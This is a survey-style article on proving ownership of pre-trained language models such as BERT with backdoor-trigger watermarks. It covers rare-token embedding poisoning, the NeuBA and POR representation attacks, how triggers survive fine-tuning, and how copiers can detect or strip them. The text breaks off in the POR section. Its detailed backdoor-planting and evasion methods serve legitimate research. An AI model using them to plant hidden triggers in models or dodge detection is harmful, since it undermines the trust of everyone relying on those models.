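# Proving ownership of pre-trained language models with backdoor triggers: methods built for classification

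## How an owner can prove a model is theirs by querying it

Model watermarking means hiding a mark in a machine-learning model so that its owner can later recognise a copy. The owner of a language model usually does this by training it to respond in a secret, planned way to certain words. The owner then sends those words to a service that may be running a copy and looks for the response. Researchers have worked on such marks for pre-trained language models since about 2021, and most have tested their methods on text classification, which sorts texts into a few categories.

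Suppose a firm spends heavily to train a language model like BERT, a Google model that turns passages of text into vectors, and offers its model under a paid licence. Another company obtains a copy without a licence, adapts it to film reviews and sells a sentiment service that labels each customer's review "positive" or "negative". If the firm suspects that the service uses its model, it can open an account and pay to submit as many texts as it wants, but it sees only one label for each.

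*PLMmark*, a 2023 watermarking scheme by Li, Cheng and colleagues, addresses almost this situation. Ownership is hard to prove from a model's answers because a good copy and a good competitor give much the same ones. On SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences with two labels, Li and colleagues' classifiers built on unmarked versions of BERT and of RoBERTa, a similar model from other developers, scored 92.25% and 93.49%. With scores that high, the two must agree on at least 85% of the sentences, although neither is a copy of the other. The owner therefore needs an input to which only a copy would respond in a particular way.

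### What the firm can see

The firm pre-trained the model on large amounts of unlabelled text. The company then fine-tuned its copy on labelled reviews, the data for its own downstream task.

The pre-trained model alone has no output for "positive". It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes one vector, the representation, for the whole text. In BERT-style models this is usually the vector of the CLS token, a marker at the start of every text, or the average over all tokens. The company extends the model with a classifier head, a small layer with weights $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ for each label $k$. The head scores each label as $w_k \cdot v + b_k$, where $v$ is the representation, and the service returns the label with the highest score. The firm never sees this head, which did not yet exist when the firm released the model.

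An owner with access to a suspect model's files could look for a mark in its weights. Lederer, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, trace such white-box checks to a 2017 method for image models. In that method, the owner applies a secret matrix to averaged weights, turns the result into a string of bits and counts how many differ from a signature. But Lederer and colleagues consider access to the weights often unrealistic, and note that the burden of proof generally lies with whoever claims the rights. The alternative is black-box verification, in which the owner only sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs.

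In the firm's case, the company has a copy of the actual weights, including any mark in them. An imitator can also copy a model without its weights by sending a paid service many queries and training a new model on the answers. Lederer and colleagues found only two black-box methods that deal with this kind of copying.

### A backdoor as a mark

The reaction that the firm needs is what security researchers call a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, somebody tampers with a model's training so that it behaves normally on ordinary inputs and gives a wrong answer, chosen beforehand, whenever the input contains a trigger. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, proposed that the owner should plant the backdoor. In their definition, $f(x)$ is the correct label of an input $x$, $T$ is the trigger set (the secret inputs), and $T_L(x)$ is the planned label, which always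 differs from the correct one. A model $\hat{M}$ carries the backdoor if, for some small $\varepsilon$,

$$\Pr_{x \notin T}\left[\hat{M}(x) \neq f(x)\right] \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr_{x \in T}\left[\hat{M}(x) \neq T_L(x)\right] \leq \varepsilon .$$

The first probability covers ordinary inputs that have a correct label, and it keeps the model useful. The second makes the model give the planned label on almost every secret input.

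For a language model, the trigger can be a rare, meaningless word. *Watermarking PLMs on Classification Tasks by Combining Contrastive Learning with Weight Perturbation* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "cf", which turns "There is an apple tree" into "There cf is an apple tree". Before release, the firm trains its model to give nearly the same representation to all texts containing "cf". Any classification head gives equal scores to equal vectors, so these texts should all get the same label, though the firm cannot know in advance which one. The firm then sends the sentiment service a batch of reviews, first unchanged and then with "cf" added. If the service uses a copy of the firm's model, adding "cf" should change the mix of positive and negative labels to a single label, whereas an unrelated model's labels should hardly change.

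The better-known watermarks for AI-written text leave a pattern in everything a generator writes, so anyone with the right key can test an article and tell where it came from. Huang and Wu (2025), in *A Game Between the Defender and the Attacker*, call marks in the output box-free because they can be checked without seeing the model's internals or querying it. A backdoor, by contrast, doesn't mark ordinary output. A label that the company's service returned to a customer last week carries no trace of the firm's mark, so the firm can check for it only by sending the trigger itself.

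### From pictures to text

Backdoor marks began with image classifiers. Lederer and colleagues credit the first black-box scheme to a 2018 paper by Jialong Zhang and colleagues at IBM, followed shortly after by one from Adi and colleagues. *Robust Black-box Watermarking for Deep Neural Network using Inverse Document Frequency* (Yadollahi, Shoeleh and colleagues, 2021) describes several kinds of trigger that Zhang's group tried. One was a picture of a car with the string "TEST" on it, which the model learned to label as an airplane. Others were pictures from an unrelated task, such as handwriting shown to a food classifier, and pictures with added noise. VentureBeat reported that IBM might use the technique internally or build it into a product. IBM later obtained a patent on a scheme of this kind. The patent, *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking* (Gu, Huang and colleagues,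 2021), describes a black-box check for whether a remote service is running the owner's model without permission.

Adi and colleagues assigned each of 100 abstract images a random class, such as "automobile". They mixed two of these images into every batch of training data, either from the start or after ordinary training had finished. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the marked models gave all the abstract images their planned labels, while a model without the mark did so for 7%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed between 93.4% and 93.8% in every case. Because the labels are random, an unmarked model has roughly one chance in ten of matching each one, so it is extremely unlikely to match all 100. *SEW* (2026) is an attempt to make black-box marks for neural networks more robust.

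The idea was harder to apply to text than to images. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an owner can lay a faint logo over a photograph or add a noise pattern computed from a digital signature. Words can't be changed faintly, so a text trigger has to consist of whole tokens, which a reader or a filter may notice. Li and colleagues point out that, for this reason, the image schemes that tie triggers to an owner's identity do not carry over directly to text. Yadollahi and colleagues, who knew of no earlier mark for a text model, built their triggers by exchanging unimportant words between documents. Text classifiers also tend to have few labels. Three of the five datasets on which Li and colleagues tested PLMmark have only two, so an unmarked model can give the planned label half the time by chance.

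The deeper difficulty is that the firm does not know what head a customer will add. Adi and colleagues could choose the label "automobile" in advance because they were training the finished classifier, whose ten classes were already fixed. The firm in the example releases a model with no classes. Its customers may sort reviews, spam or news stories, and each trains a new head. The firm must therefore either guess the tasks beforehand or mark something the model computes before the label. This problem comes more from pre-training than from language. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Watermarking Pre-trained Encoders in Contrastive Learning*, describe the same obstacle for image encoders, whose owners do not know the later task either. Fine-tuning also changes the weights that hold the mark. Gu and colleagues give both the unknown task and fine-tuning as reasons why black-box marks in pre-trained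 language models are hard to make.

### What a mark has to achieve

Li and colleagues judge a mark by five requirements taken from a 2021 paper by Xue, Wang and Liu. *Fidelity* means the mark does not make the model worse at its ordinary work. Most groups check this by comparing accuracy with and without the mark. Huang and Wu, writing about image classifiers, set a stricter condition, requiring the marked and unmarked models to give the same prediction on nearly every test item. Fidelity also limits how much an owner can hide in the model. Adi and colleagues warn that accuracy drops if the trigger set grows too large.

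*Effectiveness* means that the owner can extract the mark and use it to pass the ownership test. It is usually measured by the extraction rate, the share of trigger queries that produce the planned response, although what counts as planned differs between papers. *Robustness* means that the mark survives changes to the model, such as fine-tuning or pruning (the deletion of neurons or weights that contribute little). The two overlap in practice. Li and colleagues list fine-tuning under robustness, but they measure effectiveness on models that have already been fine-tuned. This makes sense for a pre-trained model, because every customer fine-tunes it, honest or not.

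Li and colleagues use *reliability* to mean that a model without the mark does not pass the test. This may matter most to the firm, since a false positive means accusing an innocent competitor. Other papers define the word differently. Lederer and colleagues use "reliability" for a low rate of missed marks and call a low rate of false accusations "integrity", as do Gu and colleagues in their 2023 paper. *Task-Agnostic Language Model Watermarking via High Entropy Passthrough Layers* (Masrani, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) uses "reliability" to cover both kinds of error and protection against forgery.

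*Unforgeability*, the last of the five, concerns people who claim a model that they did not mark. The unlicensed company could search for words that happen to push the model towards one label, then present them as its own triggers. To guard against this, Adi and colleagues have the owner publish a timestamped cryptographic commitment to the triggers before any dispute arises. Nobody can read the triggers until the owner opens the commitment, and the owner cannot swap them for others later. Anyone who learns the triggers can train the model to stop reacting to them, so the basic version of the scheme relies on an honest third party, such as a judge, who sees the triggers and keeps them secret.

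### The methods side by side

The methods for text differ mainly in where the model's planned response to a trigger appears. Yadollahi and colleagues train a finished classifier to give triggered texts a chosen label. *Watermarking Pre-trained Language Models with Backdooring* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) does the same for a pre-trained model, one task at a time or several together. NeuBA and POR, two backdoor attacks from 2021 that Li and colleagues use for comparison, map triggered texts to vectors fixed in advance. PLMmark and the 2023 method of Gu and colleagues make the vectors of triggered texts similar to each other and different from those of ordinary texts, without fixing them in advance.

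A few methods work without labels. Masrani and colleagues describe three from other groups. Peng and colleagues (2023) mark the embeddings, the vectors that a service returns to its customers. Xiang and colleagues (2021) plant special phrases in the output of text generators, and Chen, Cheng and Huang (2023) train a model to produce chosen words when a trigger appears. Masrani's own group makes the output nearly random when the prompt contains a secret key. They measure the change as a rise in entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly over possible next tokens.

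| Method | Object protected | What the owner must know in advance | Signal | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | Image classifier | Classes and training data | Planned labels on abstract images | Nearly all trigger images get their planned labels |
| Yadollahi and colleagues | Text classifier | Training texts and their labels | Swapped labels on altered documents | Trigger documents get the swapped labels |
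| Gu and colleagues, 2022 | Pre-trained language model | The downstream tasks, with a stand-in dataset for each | One target label per task | Extraction rate above a threshold |
| NeuBA and POR | None (built as attacks on pre-trained language models) | Nothing about the downstream task | Fixed representation, hence a shared label | None for ownership |
| Li and colleagues (PLMmark) | Pre-trained language model | Nothing when marking; labelled texts for the task when checking | Triggered texts take the label that the trigger gets alone | Valid digital signature, then share of matching labels above a threshold |
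| Gu and colleagues, 2023 | Pre-trained language model | Nothing about the downstream task | Labels of triggered texts pile up in one class | Chi-square test on label counts with and without the trigger |
| Peng and colleagues | Embeddings that a service returns | Word frequencies | Embedding shift on texts rich in triggers | Whether embeddings move as planned |
| Xiang and colleagues | Text-generation model | The generation task | Special phrases in the output | Count of the phrases after trigger prompts |
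| Chen, Cheng and Huang | Sequence-to-sequence model (built as an attack) | Training pairs of input and output | Chosen words in the output | Whether the words appear |
| Masrani and colleagues | Pre-trained language model, for classification or generation | Nothing about the downstream task | Higher entropy when the prompt contains the key | Share of prompts whose entropy rises by a set amount |

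## Marks that force a chosen label

In the most direct backdoor for text, the owner trains the model to give planned labels to chosen inputs, as Adi and colleagues did with abstract images. Yadollahi and colleagues did this in 2021 for a finished text classifier. A year later, Gu, Huang and colleagues tried it for a pre-trained model that somebody else would fine-tune, and most of the awkward parts of their method come from that difference.

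### Documents with exchanged words

The owner of a text classifier needs documents that the marked model will label in a way no honest competitor's model would. Yadollahi and colleagues make them by exchanging words between two documents of different classes. They choose the words by TF-IDF, a standard score for how characteristic a word is of a document. For a word $w$ in a document $D$, the score is

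$$S_{w,D} = tf_{w,D} \times \log\frac{N}{df_w},$$

where $tf_{w,D}$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in $D$, $N$ is the number of documents and $df_w$ is the number of documents that contain $w$. In a collection of film reviews, "film" scores close to zero because almost every review contains it. The name of a minor character scores high in the one review that keeps mentioning it.

To make a pair of triggers, the owner takes a positive and a negative review, removes punctuation and very common words such as "the", and scores the remaining words. The owner then swaps the 80 lowest-scoring words of one review with those of the other, and swaps the two labels. The formerly positive review keeps its most characteristic words but is now labelled "negative". Yadollahi's group made 200 such documents from IMDB film reviews and 100 from a collection of e-mails sorted into spam and legitimate mail.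 They trained the classifier on these documents together with the ordinary training data.

The marked IMDB classifier gave the exchanged label to 98.0% of its trigger documents, and the marked e-mail classifier to 88.3%. Unmarked classifiers did so for 10.5% and 12.8%, respectively. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell from 93.5% to 92.02% for the IMDB classifier and from 98.3% to 97.5% for the e-mail classifier.

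The design is attractive because unmarked models match few of the planned labels. The planned label is the opposite of what most of the document still suggests, so a competent unmarked classifier gives the original label. It should therefore match fewer planned labels than a poor classifier would, and fewer than the half expected by chance with two labels.

The choice of words clearly matters, but the reason is less clear. When Yadollahi's group exchanged the 80 highest-scoring words instead, the marked classifiers gave only about 54% of the planned labels. The group attributes this to the network's reliance on high-scoring words, which is hard to reconcile with another of their figures. If those words decided the class, moving them into another document would make an unmarked model give the exchanged label most of the time, but the unmarked IMDB model gave it only 8.4% of the time. TF-IDF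 measures how unusual a word is, and the unusual words in a film review are often names rather than opinions. The group also lists a document length of 19 for the e-mails, so it is unclear how they could take 80 words from each.

A bigger gap is fine-tuning. Yadollahi's group list it among the changes that a mark must survive, but they test only pruning. Even there, they report how well the pruned classifier does its ordinary task, not how many trigger documents still get their planned labels. The design also makes no provision for fine-tuning. The classifier memorises particular documents together with labels from its own task. If a company copies the IMDB classifier, replaces its head and retrains it to sort news stories, the labels "positive" and "negative" no longer exist, so the owner cannot check whether the trigger documents still get them.

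### Putting the mark in a word's vector

A mark for a pre-trained model needs to be somewhere that fine-tuning is unlikely to disturb. One candidate is the table of word embeddings, which holds one vector for each token in the model's vocabulary. The model looks up a token's vector whenever the token occurs in a text. In the BERT version that most of these papers use, the table has about 30,000 vectors of 768 numbers each.

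*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) studies attacks rather than ownership, but it explains why a backdoor stored in a rare token's vector might survive fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would alter the training error. If a token never occurs in the customer's data, its vector has no effect on the error, so its gradient is zero and the vector doesn't change. Kurita's group therefore chose as triggers five letter pairs that occur fewer than 5,000 times in a large collection of books: "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb". Several later groups, including Gu's, used the same five.

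Kurita's attack also altered the rest of the model. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, showed that the trigger's vector is enough. They start from a finished classifier, insert the trigger at random places in a batch of texts and measure the error $\ell$ against the label they want. They then change only the trigger's vector $e$, and after each step they stretch or shrink it back to the length of the original vector $e_0$:

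$$e \leftarrow e - \alpha \nabla_e \ell, \qquad e \leftarrow e \cdot \frac{\lVert e_0 \rVert}{\lVert e \rVert},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Restoring the length makes the change harder to notice, since an unusually long vector might give the trigger away.

The backdoor does not lower accuracy on texts without the trigger, because they pass through the same weights as before. Yang's group tested a BERT classifier that scored 92.55% on the SST-2 film-review sentences both before and after they added the backdoor. With the backdoor, it gave the target label to all triggered sentences from the other class, compared with 8.96% without it.

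The backdoor also survived further training. Yang and colleagues planted it using either SST-2 or IMDB, then fine-tuned the model on clean data from one of the two, and the backdoor still changed between 98.33% and 100% of the labels. The hardest case was a backdoor planted with short SST-2 sentences and tested on long IMDB reviews, where the older method of retraining the whole model changed only 34.60% of the labels. However, all four dataset combinations involve the same task with the same two labels.

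Fine-tuning can change how a model reacts to a trigger even when the trigger's vector stays the same, because it also alters the layers that process the vector. Kurita and colleagues' triggers changed every predicted label on SST-2 after fine-tuning with their usual learning rate of 0.00002. With a learning rate of 0.00005, which moves the weights further at each training step, the triggers changed 65% of the labels.

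A word that is rare in one dataset may not be rare in another. A second paper from Yang's group, *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021), reports on rare-word triggers in a detector of toxic comments. After the detector was fine-tuned on Twitter posts, the triggers worked on only 34.39% of texts. The researchers explain that some swear words are split into fragments identical to the triggers. Those fragments occurred in the new data, so fine-tuning could change their vectors.

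### Marking a model that has no labels yet

Gu, Huang and colleagues adapted the single-vector attack to the position of the firm that releases a model like BERT. Because such a model has no labels of its own, the owner has to build a temporary classifier first and then throw most of it away:

1. The owner guesses a task that customers will have, such as sentiment classification, and obtains a labelled dataset to stand in for theirs. The owner also picks a target label, for instance "positive".
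2. The owner adds a classifier head to the pre-trained model and fine-tunes the whole on the clean stand-in data. Gu's group used three passes through the data.
3. The owner inserts the trigger into the stand-in texts, once for every 100 words, and changes their labels to the target. One more pass of training follows, at a learning rate of 0.05 instead of 0.00002, and this pass updates only the trigger's word embedding.
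4. The owner copies the new embedding into the original pre-trained model, over the trigger's old one, and releases that model. The temporary classifier has served its purpose.

The released model differs from the unmarked one in a few rows of its word embedding table. After the unlicensed company has fine-tuned its copy, the owner adds "cf" to negative reviews and counts how many the copy labels "positive".

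The vector has to do more here than in Yang's attack, because step 3 fits it to the owner's fine-tuned weights, which the company never receives. The mark can work only if the company's training produces a network that responds to the vector in much the same way. This is plausible for sentiment, because the trigger may act like an extremely enthusiastic word, and any sentiment classifier has to learn to recognize enthusiasm. Kurita's group had tried a cruder version of the same idea, giving the trigger the average vector of ten words with a clear leaning, such as "great" and "amazing". Used alone in a harsh fine-tuning test, this changed 30% to 39% of the labels.

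Gu's group measure success by the watermark extraction success rate, or WESR. For a target label $y^*$ and a trigger $t$, it is the share of texts from the other classes that the model moves into the target class:

$$\mathrm{WESR} = \frac{\#\{(x,y) : y \neq y^*,\ \hat{M}(x \oplus t) = y^*\}}{\#\{(x,y) : y \neq y^*\}},$$

where $x \oplus t$ is the text $x$ with the trigger inserted. The definition leaves out texts that already belong to the target class, since any good classifier would give them that label anyway. An unmarked model still scores above zero because it makes mistakes. In the fine-tuning tests by Yang and colleagues, unmarked models gave the target label to 7.24% of triggered SST-2 sentences and 8.65% of triggered IMDB reviews. How far above such figures a suspect model must score before the firm can accuse anyone is a separate matter.

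The experiments differ in how much the owner knows about the customer. In the *known-dataset* setting, the owner makes the mark with the same dataset that the customer later uses for fine-tuning. In the *known-task* setting, the owner knows only the task and has to use a different dataset for it, such as IMDB when the customer uses SST-2. The second setting is more realistic, though it still assumes the owner knows a lot about the customer. A third setting, in which the owner marks a finished classifier and nobody fine-tunes it afterwards, gives an upper limit for the other two.

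For a single task, marks on finished classifiers worked almost every time on most datasets. In the known-task setting, the success rate was 92.00% for sentiment, 100% for topic classification and 99.71% for natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

The known-dataset setting brought two exceptions. On PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that either are or are not paraphrases, the rate was only 67.39%. On MNLI, a large inference dataset, it fell from nearly 100% on the finished classifier to 6.95%. Gu's group suggest that MNLI covers many genres of text, so the owner's training and the customer's may settle on different solutions. This may be right, but it doesn't easily explain why a mark made with MNLI reached 99.71% after the customer fine-tuned on SNLI, another inference dataset, yet failed when the customer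 used the same MNLI data as the owner. A rare trigger's vector should hardly have moved in either case. The likelier cause is that the layers above had come to process it differently, which the argument from zero gradients does not rule out.

### Rare words and a nonsense phrase

The five letter pairs are weak secrets because someone who suspects a mark can search for them. Kurita and colleagues proposed trying every word in the vocabulary on a sample of texts and plotting how often each word changes the label against how common the word is. A rare word that changes nearly every label is probably a trigger. Gu's group used a quicker version on their own marked models. They submitted each vocabulary word by itself and recorded how much probability the model gave to its preferred label. The rare-word triggers were clearly separated from all the other words. A company with a copy of the firm's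 model could run this check on its own service in about 30,000 short queries, then overwrite the vectors of the words it found.

As an alternative, Gu's group used a combination of common words, "green idea nose elephant joke". Most of the five words did not stand out in the same test, because no single word needs a strong effect on its own. Finding the combination by trial and error would mean searching roughly $2 \times 10^{20}$ sets of five tokens.

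When a trigger is a phrase, parts of it can also set off the backdoor. Yang, Lin and colleagues trained a film-review classifier to react to a long sentence about going to the cinema with friends. The complete sentence changed the label of 95.97% of the texts, but the fragment "I have watched this movie with my friends" changed 94.41%. Reviewers often write such things, so an owner's product would misclassify ordinary customers' texts.

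Their remedy is to add correctly labelled texts that contain all but one of the trigger words to the training data, alongside the texts with the whole trigger and the target label. The extra texts must come from every class, because if they all carried one label, the incomplete trigger would become a backdoor for that label. With three trigger words on IMDB, the full trigger still worked on 95.66% of texts, while fragments of it worked on 8.35% on average, down from 63.85% for the method without the extra texts. Gu's group train their five-word phrase in a similar way, so that sub-sequences of it do not change the label.

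Common words, however, do not have the protection of the zero gradient. A customer's film reviews may well contain "joke" and "idea", and fine-tuning will then adjust those words' vectors. Yang, Lin and colleagues used three-word triggers. After fine-tuning on IMDB, their backdoor still worked on 94.23% of texts when planted with Amazon reviews, but on 40.21% when planted with Yelp reviews. They attribute the gap to Amazon having many more film reviews. Gu's phrase held up better than these results might suggest. On SST-2, its success rate hardly depended on the batch size or on the learning rate, up to 0.0001, and at 0.001 the fine-tuning itself failed. That was one task, and other groups have since retested the method under their own conditions.

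The company could also screen incoming queries instead of searching the model. A language model can measure how surprising a text is, and removing a word that does not belong makes the text less surprising. Yang, Lin and colleagues removed each word in turn and flagged the 10% whose removal reduced surprise the most. This caught rare-word triggers in more than 98% of film, product and business reviews, but in only about 70% of toxic-comment texts, which already contain many odd words. By their analysis, common words inserted at random should stand out too. "Green idea nose elephant joke" in the middle of a review might therefore be easier to spot than Gu's test suggests, because that test looks for triggers only in the model.

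### Several tasks with one trigger

The firm's customers will not all classify sentiment. Gu's group therefore trained one trigger for several tasks together. The owner builds a temporary classifier for each of $m$ tasks and picks a target label for each. At every step the owner computes the gradient of the trigger's vector on each task, adds the gradients up and makes a single change:

$$e \leftarrow e - \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_e \ell_k, \qquad e \leftarrow e \cdot \frac{\lVert e_0 \rVert}{\lVert e \rVert}.$$

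Here $\ell_k$ is the error against the target label of task $k$, and the second step restores the vector's length, as in Yang's attack. The same vector has to push film reviews towards "positive", sentence pairs in an inference task towards "neutral", and so on. For comparison, Gu's group also learned a separate vector for each task and averaged them.

In the known-dataset setting, the customer fine-tunes on IMDB, on SNLI or on PAWS. The extraction rates, in per cent, were:

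| Mark made for | IMDB | SNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB only, rare words | 99.89 | 11.27 | 21.30 |
| SNLI only, rare words | 4.92 | 99.92 | 11.41 |
| PAWS only, rare words | 17.56 | 7.02 | 67.39 |
| Average of separate vectors | 0.41 | 7.64 | 10.67 |
| All three together, rare words | 95.18 | 98.78 | 75.86 |
| All three together, common words | 94.15 | 89.74 | 95.07 |

A mark made for IMDB works almost perfectly on IMDB and hardly at all on SNLI. Training one mark on IMDB, SNLI and PAWS together largely solves this. The joint mark also has a higher success rate on PAWS than a mark made for PAWS alone, though the reason is not obvious. Averaging the vectors made separately for each task fails on all three, so the gain comes from the joint training.

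The known-task setting gives a more mixed picture. The owner now makes the mark with IMDB, MNLI and AG News, a collection of news stories, while the customers use SST-2, SNLI and 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages sorted by topic:

| Mark made for | SST-2 | SNLI | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB only, rare words | 92.00 | 31.36 | 9.47 |
| MNLI only, rare words | 69.22 | 99.71 | 16.58 |
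| AG News only, rare words | 95.82 | 21.65 | 100.00 |
| Average of separate vectors | 88.60 | 7.31 | 83.92 |
| All three together, rare words | 94.03 | 74.63 | 100.00 |
| All three together, common words | 80.03 | 98.06 | 72.07 |

Gu's group conclude that the owner can extract the marks with a success rate of more than 90%, but this overstates the results for marks that cover several tasks. Across both tables, seven of the twelve rates for these jointly trained marks exceed 90%. In the known-task setting, the rare words reach 74.63% on SNLI, while the phrase reaches 80.03% on SST-2 and 72.07% on 20 Newsgroups. A rate of 72% is still far above what mistakes alone would normally produce, so it may well be usable as evidence. But neither kind of trigger is reliably stronger, and an owner could not have predicted which task would have the lowest rate.

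Accuracy on ordinary texts stayed within about two percentage points of the unmarked models. For the jointly marked models, the largest gap was on 20 Newsgroups, where both scored 93.92%, against 95.94% without the mark. When the triggers are rare words, the mark is unlikely to have caused the gap, because texts without the trigger never use the altered vectors. Differences between fine-tuning runs could explain much of it.

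### The owner has to know the labels

The off-diagonal rates in the two tables are for cases where the firm guesses the wrong task. In the first table, a mark made for one task reaches between 4.92% and 21.30% on the others, not much more than ordinary mistakes would give. SST-2 is an exception in the second table, where a mark made for news topics moves 95.82% of SST-2's negative sentences to "positive", more than the mark made for IMDB does. Gu's group read this as a sign that marks transfer better than expected.

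Another, less encouraging reading is that SST-2 has two labels and short sentences, so a strong trigger may overwhelm the rest of the text and push every input to one label. Whether that label is "positive" could then be partly luck. The averaged vector's 0.41% on IMDB supports this reading, because an unmarked model would mislabel more negative reviews than that. The trigger seems to have pushed reviews strongly towards "negative", which counts as a failure under WESR because the owner had chosen "positive".

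The tests also don't reflect how much labels can vary within one task. AG News and 20 Newsgroups use different topic labels, so Gu's group kept only the two topics that both collections share, "sport" and science and technology, and made "sport" the target. A customer who sorts news into politics, business and weather would have no "sport" label for the firm to look for. The same problem applies to a sentiment service that gives one to five stars. The firm would need to predict the customer's categories as well as the subject. Gu's group acknowledge that their method requires the owner to know which tasks people will build on the model, and they leave unknown tasks to future work.

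Marking a word vector does not require forcing a chosen label. *VertMark* (Cheng, Kong and colleagues, 2026) marks models for specialised fields such as medicine by overwriting a rare token's vector with a slightly altered copy of a common medical word's vector. This takes a few seconds and no training. The owner later submits pairs of texts that differ only in which of the two words they contain, and checks whether the service treats the words as synonyms. Swapping one word often leaves a label unchanged anyway, so for tasks with labels Cheng and colleagues compare the result with those of control substitutions. They also object that nothing ties a trigger like "cf" to a particular owner, and they select their own triggers with a private key.

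## Marks that move the representation of triggered text

A mark that forces a chosen label is of little use if the owner guesses the customer's task or labels wrongly. The owner can avoid guessing by marking the representation instead, so that all triggered texts get nearly the same vector. Any head will then give them all the same label, though which label depends on the head.

### A fixed vector under two different heads

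Suppose that a representation consists of two numbers instead of BERT's 768. Positive reviews lie near $(0.8, 0)$ and negative ones near $(-0.8, 0)$. The firm has trained its model to return $v = (1, 1)$ for any text that contains "cf". The unlicensed company adds a head to its copy, and training happens to end with the weights $w_+ = (0.5, 0.3)$ and $w_- = (-0.5, -0.3)$ and the offsets $b_+ = 0.1$ and $b_- = 0$. The two scores, or logits, for a triggered text are

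$$w_+ \cdot v + b_+ = 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9, \qquad w_- \cdot v + b_- = -0.5 - 0.3 = -0.8 .$$

The service answers "positive". Nothing about the review itself enters the calculation, so a furious review and an admiring one get the same scores. But another training run on the same reviews might have ended with $w_+ = (0.5, -0.7)$ and $w_- = (-0.5, 0.7)$, and then every triggered text would be "negative":

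| Text | Vector | Head A: scores for positive and negative | Head B: scores for positive and negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive review | (0.8, 0) | 0.5 and −0.4: positive | 0.5 and −0.4: positive |
| Negative review | (−0.8, 0) | −0.3 and 0.4: negative | −0.3 and 0.4: negative |
| Any text with "cf" | (1, 1) | 0.9 and −0.8: positive | −0.1 and 0.2: negative |

The two heads perform equally well on the company's task. They differ only in their weights for the second number, which is zero for every ordinary review. Those weights don't affect the training error, so they keep their random initial values, which decide the label of the triggered texts. Real representations don't separate ordinary and triggered texts this cleanly, but the label of a vector in a region without ordinary texts will still depend largely on chance in training.

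In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned one marked BERT model with five random seeds and found that the label a trigger produced changed from seed to seed.

The example also shows how fine-tuning can weaken the mark. Fine-tuning also changes the layers below the head, so the triggered vector drifts. If it drifts from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 0.7)$, head A still outputs "positive", with scores of 0.81 and −0.71. Head B's scores become 0.11 and −0.01, and its label changes. If only some triggered texts drift this far, the firm sees a mixture of labels. The mark is safest when the vector lies far from the boundary where the two scores are equal, but the firm cannot know where a customer's boundary will be.

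### Why several triggers help

One trigger can be enough to show that labels collapse, but there may be an innocent explanation, since a spam filter might reasonably treat any strange token as a sign of spam. It is harder to explain why one strange token changes the label to "spam" and another changes it to "legitimate". An attacker, by contrast, would want several triggers in order to produce whichever label is useful.

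If each trigger lands on one of two labels at random, six triggers all land on the same label with probability $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$, or about 3%, because each of the other five must match the first. With $n$ triggers and $k$ labels, the expected share of labels that at least one trigger reaches is $1 - (1 - 1/k)^n$. For six triggers and four labels, this is 82%.

This assumes that the triggers get independent labels, which depends on their target vectors. If a two-label head has negligible offsets, the label it assigns depends on the sign of $(w_+ - w_-) \cdot v$. When the weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution, two vectors at right angles get independent signs, while two similar vectors usually get the same sign. A vector and its negative always get different labels. The choice of target vectors therefore strongly affects whether the owner's triggers reach both labels.

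### NeuBA and POR: vectors fixed in advance

Zhang's group called their attack NeuBA, short for neuron-level backdoor attack. They continued BERT's pre-training on a collection of books, with copies of the texts that contained a trigger, and minimised the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{PT} + \mathcal{L}_{BD}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{PT}$ is the usual pre-training loss, which keeps the model useful. For BERT, it includes guessing hidden words. $\mathcal{L}_{BD}$ measures how far the representation of a text with trigger $t$ is from the target vector $v_t$. BERT's six triggers were mathematical symbols such as "≡" and "⊗", each with its own target. Zhang's group wanted the targets far apart. *UOR* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), a later attack, describes them as "alternating orthogonalized vectors", meaning they lie at right angles to each other, which makes the triggers independent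 in the idealised case above.

After BERT was fine-tuned for sentiment, abusive language and spam, NeuBA's triggers moved between 91.9% and 100% of texts into a given label. These rates overstate how well the method would work as a watermark, because Zhang and colleagues count only the most successful trigger for each label. An attacker can try all six triggers and keep the best, but an owner who has committed to certain triggers before a dispute has to take their average. The rates for one of the two labels in each task also varied between seeds, with standard deviations of 14 to 16 percentage points.

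POR, which stands for "predefined output representation", appeared later the same year. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, start with two copies of a pre-trained model and freeze one as a reference. They train the other so that ordinary texts keep their old vectors. In a triggered text, only the vector of the CLS token, the one that the head reads, moves to the target $V$:

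$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} = \sum_i \mathrm{MSE}(T_i, T'_i), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{triggered}} = \sum_{i \neq \mathrm{CLS}} \mathrm{MSE}(T_i, T'_i) + \mathrm{MSE}(T_{\mathrm{CLS}}, V).$$

$T_i$ is the vector that the trained copy computes for token $i$, $T'_i$ is the frozen copy's vector for the same token, and MSE is the mean squared difference. For nine triggers, Shen's group used 20,000 texts per trigger and 100,000 ordinary texts.

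Their targets contain only 1 and −1. The reason is that if one trigger has the target $V$, a second with the target $-V$ should get the other label. In the table above, $(-1, -1)$ is "negative" under head A and "positive" under head B, the reverse of $(1, 1)$ in both cases. This works as long as the head's offsets do not outweigh its weights. For tasks with more labels, Shen and colleagues tried two patterns:

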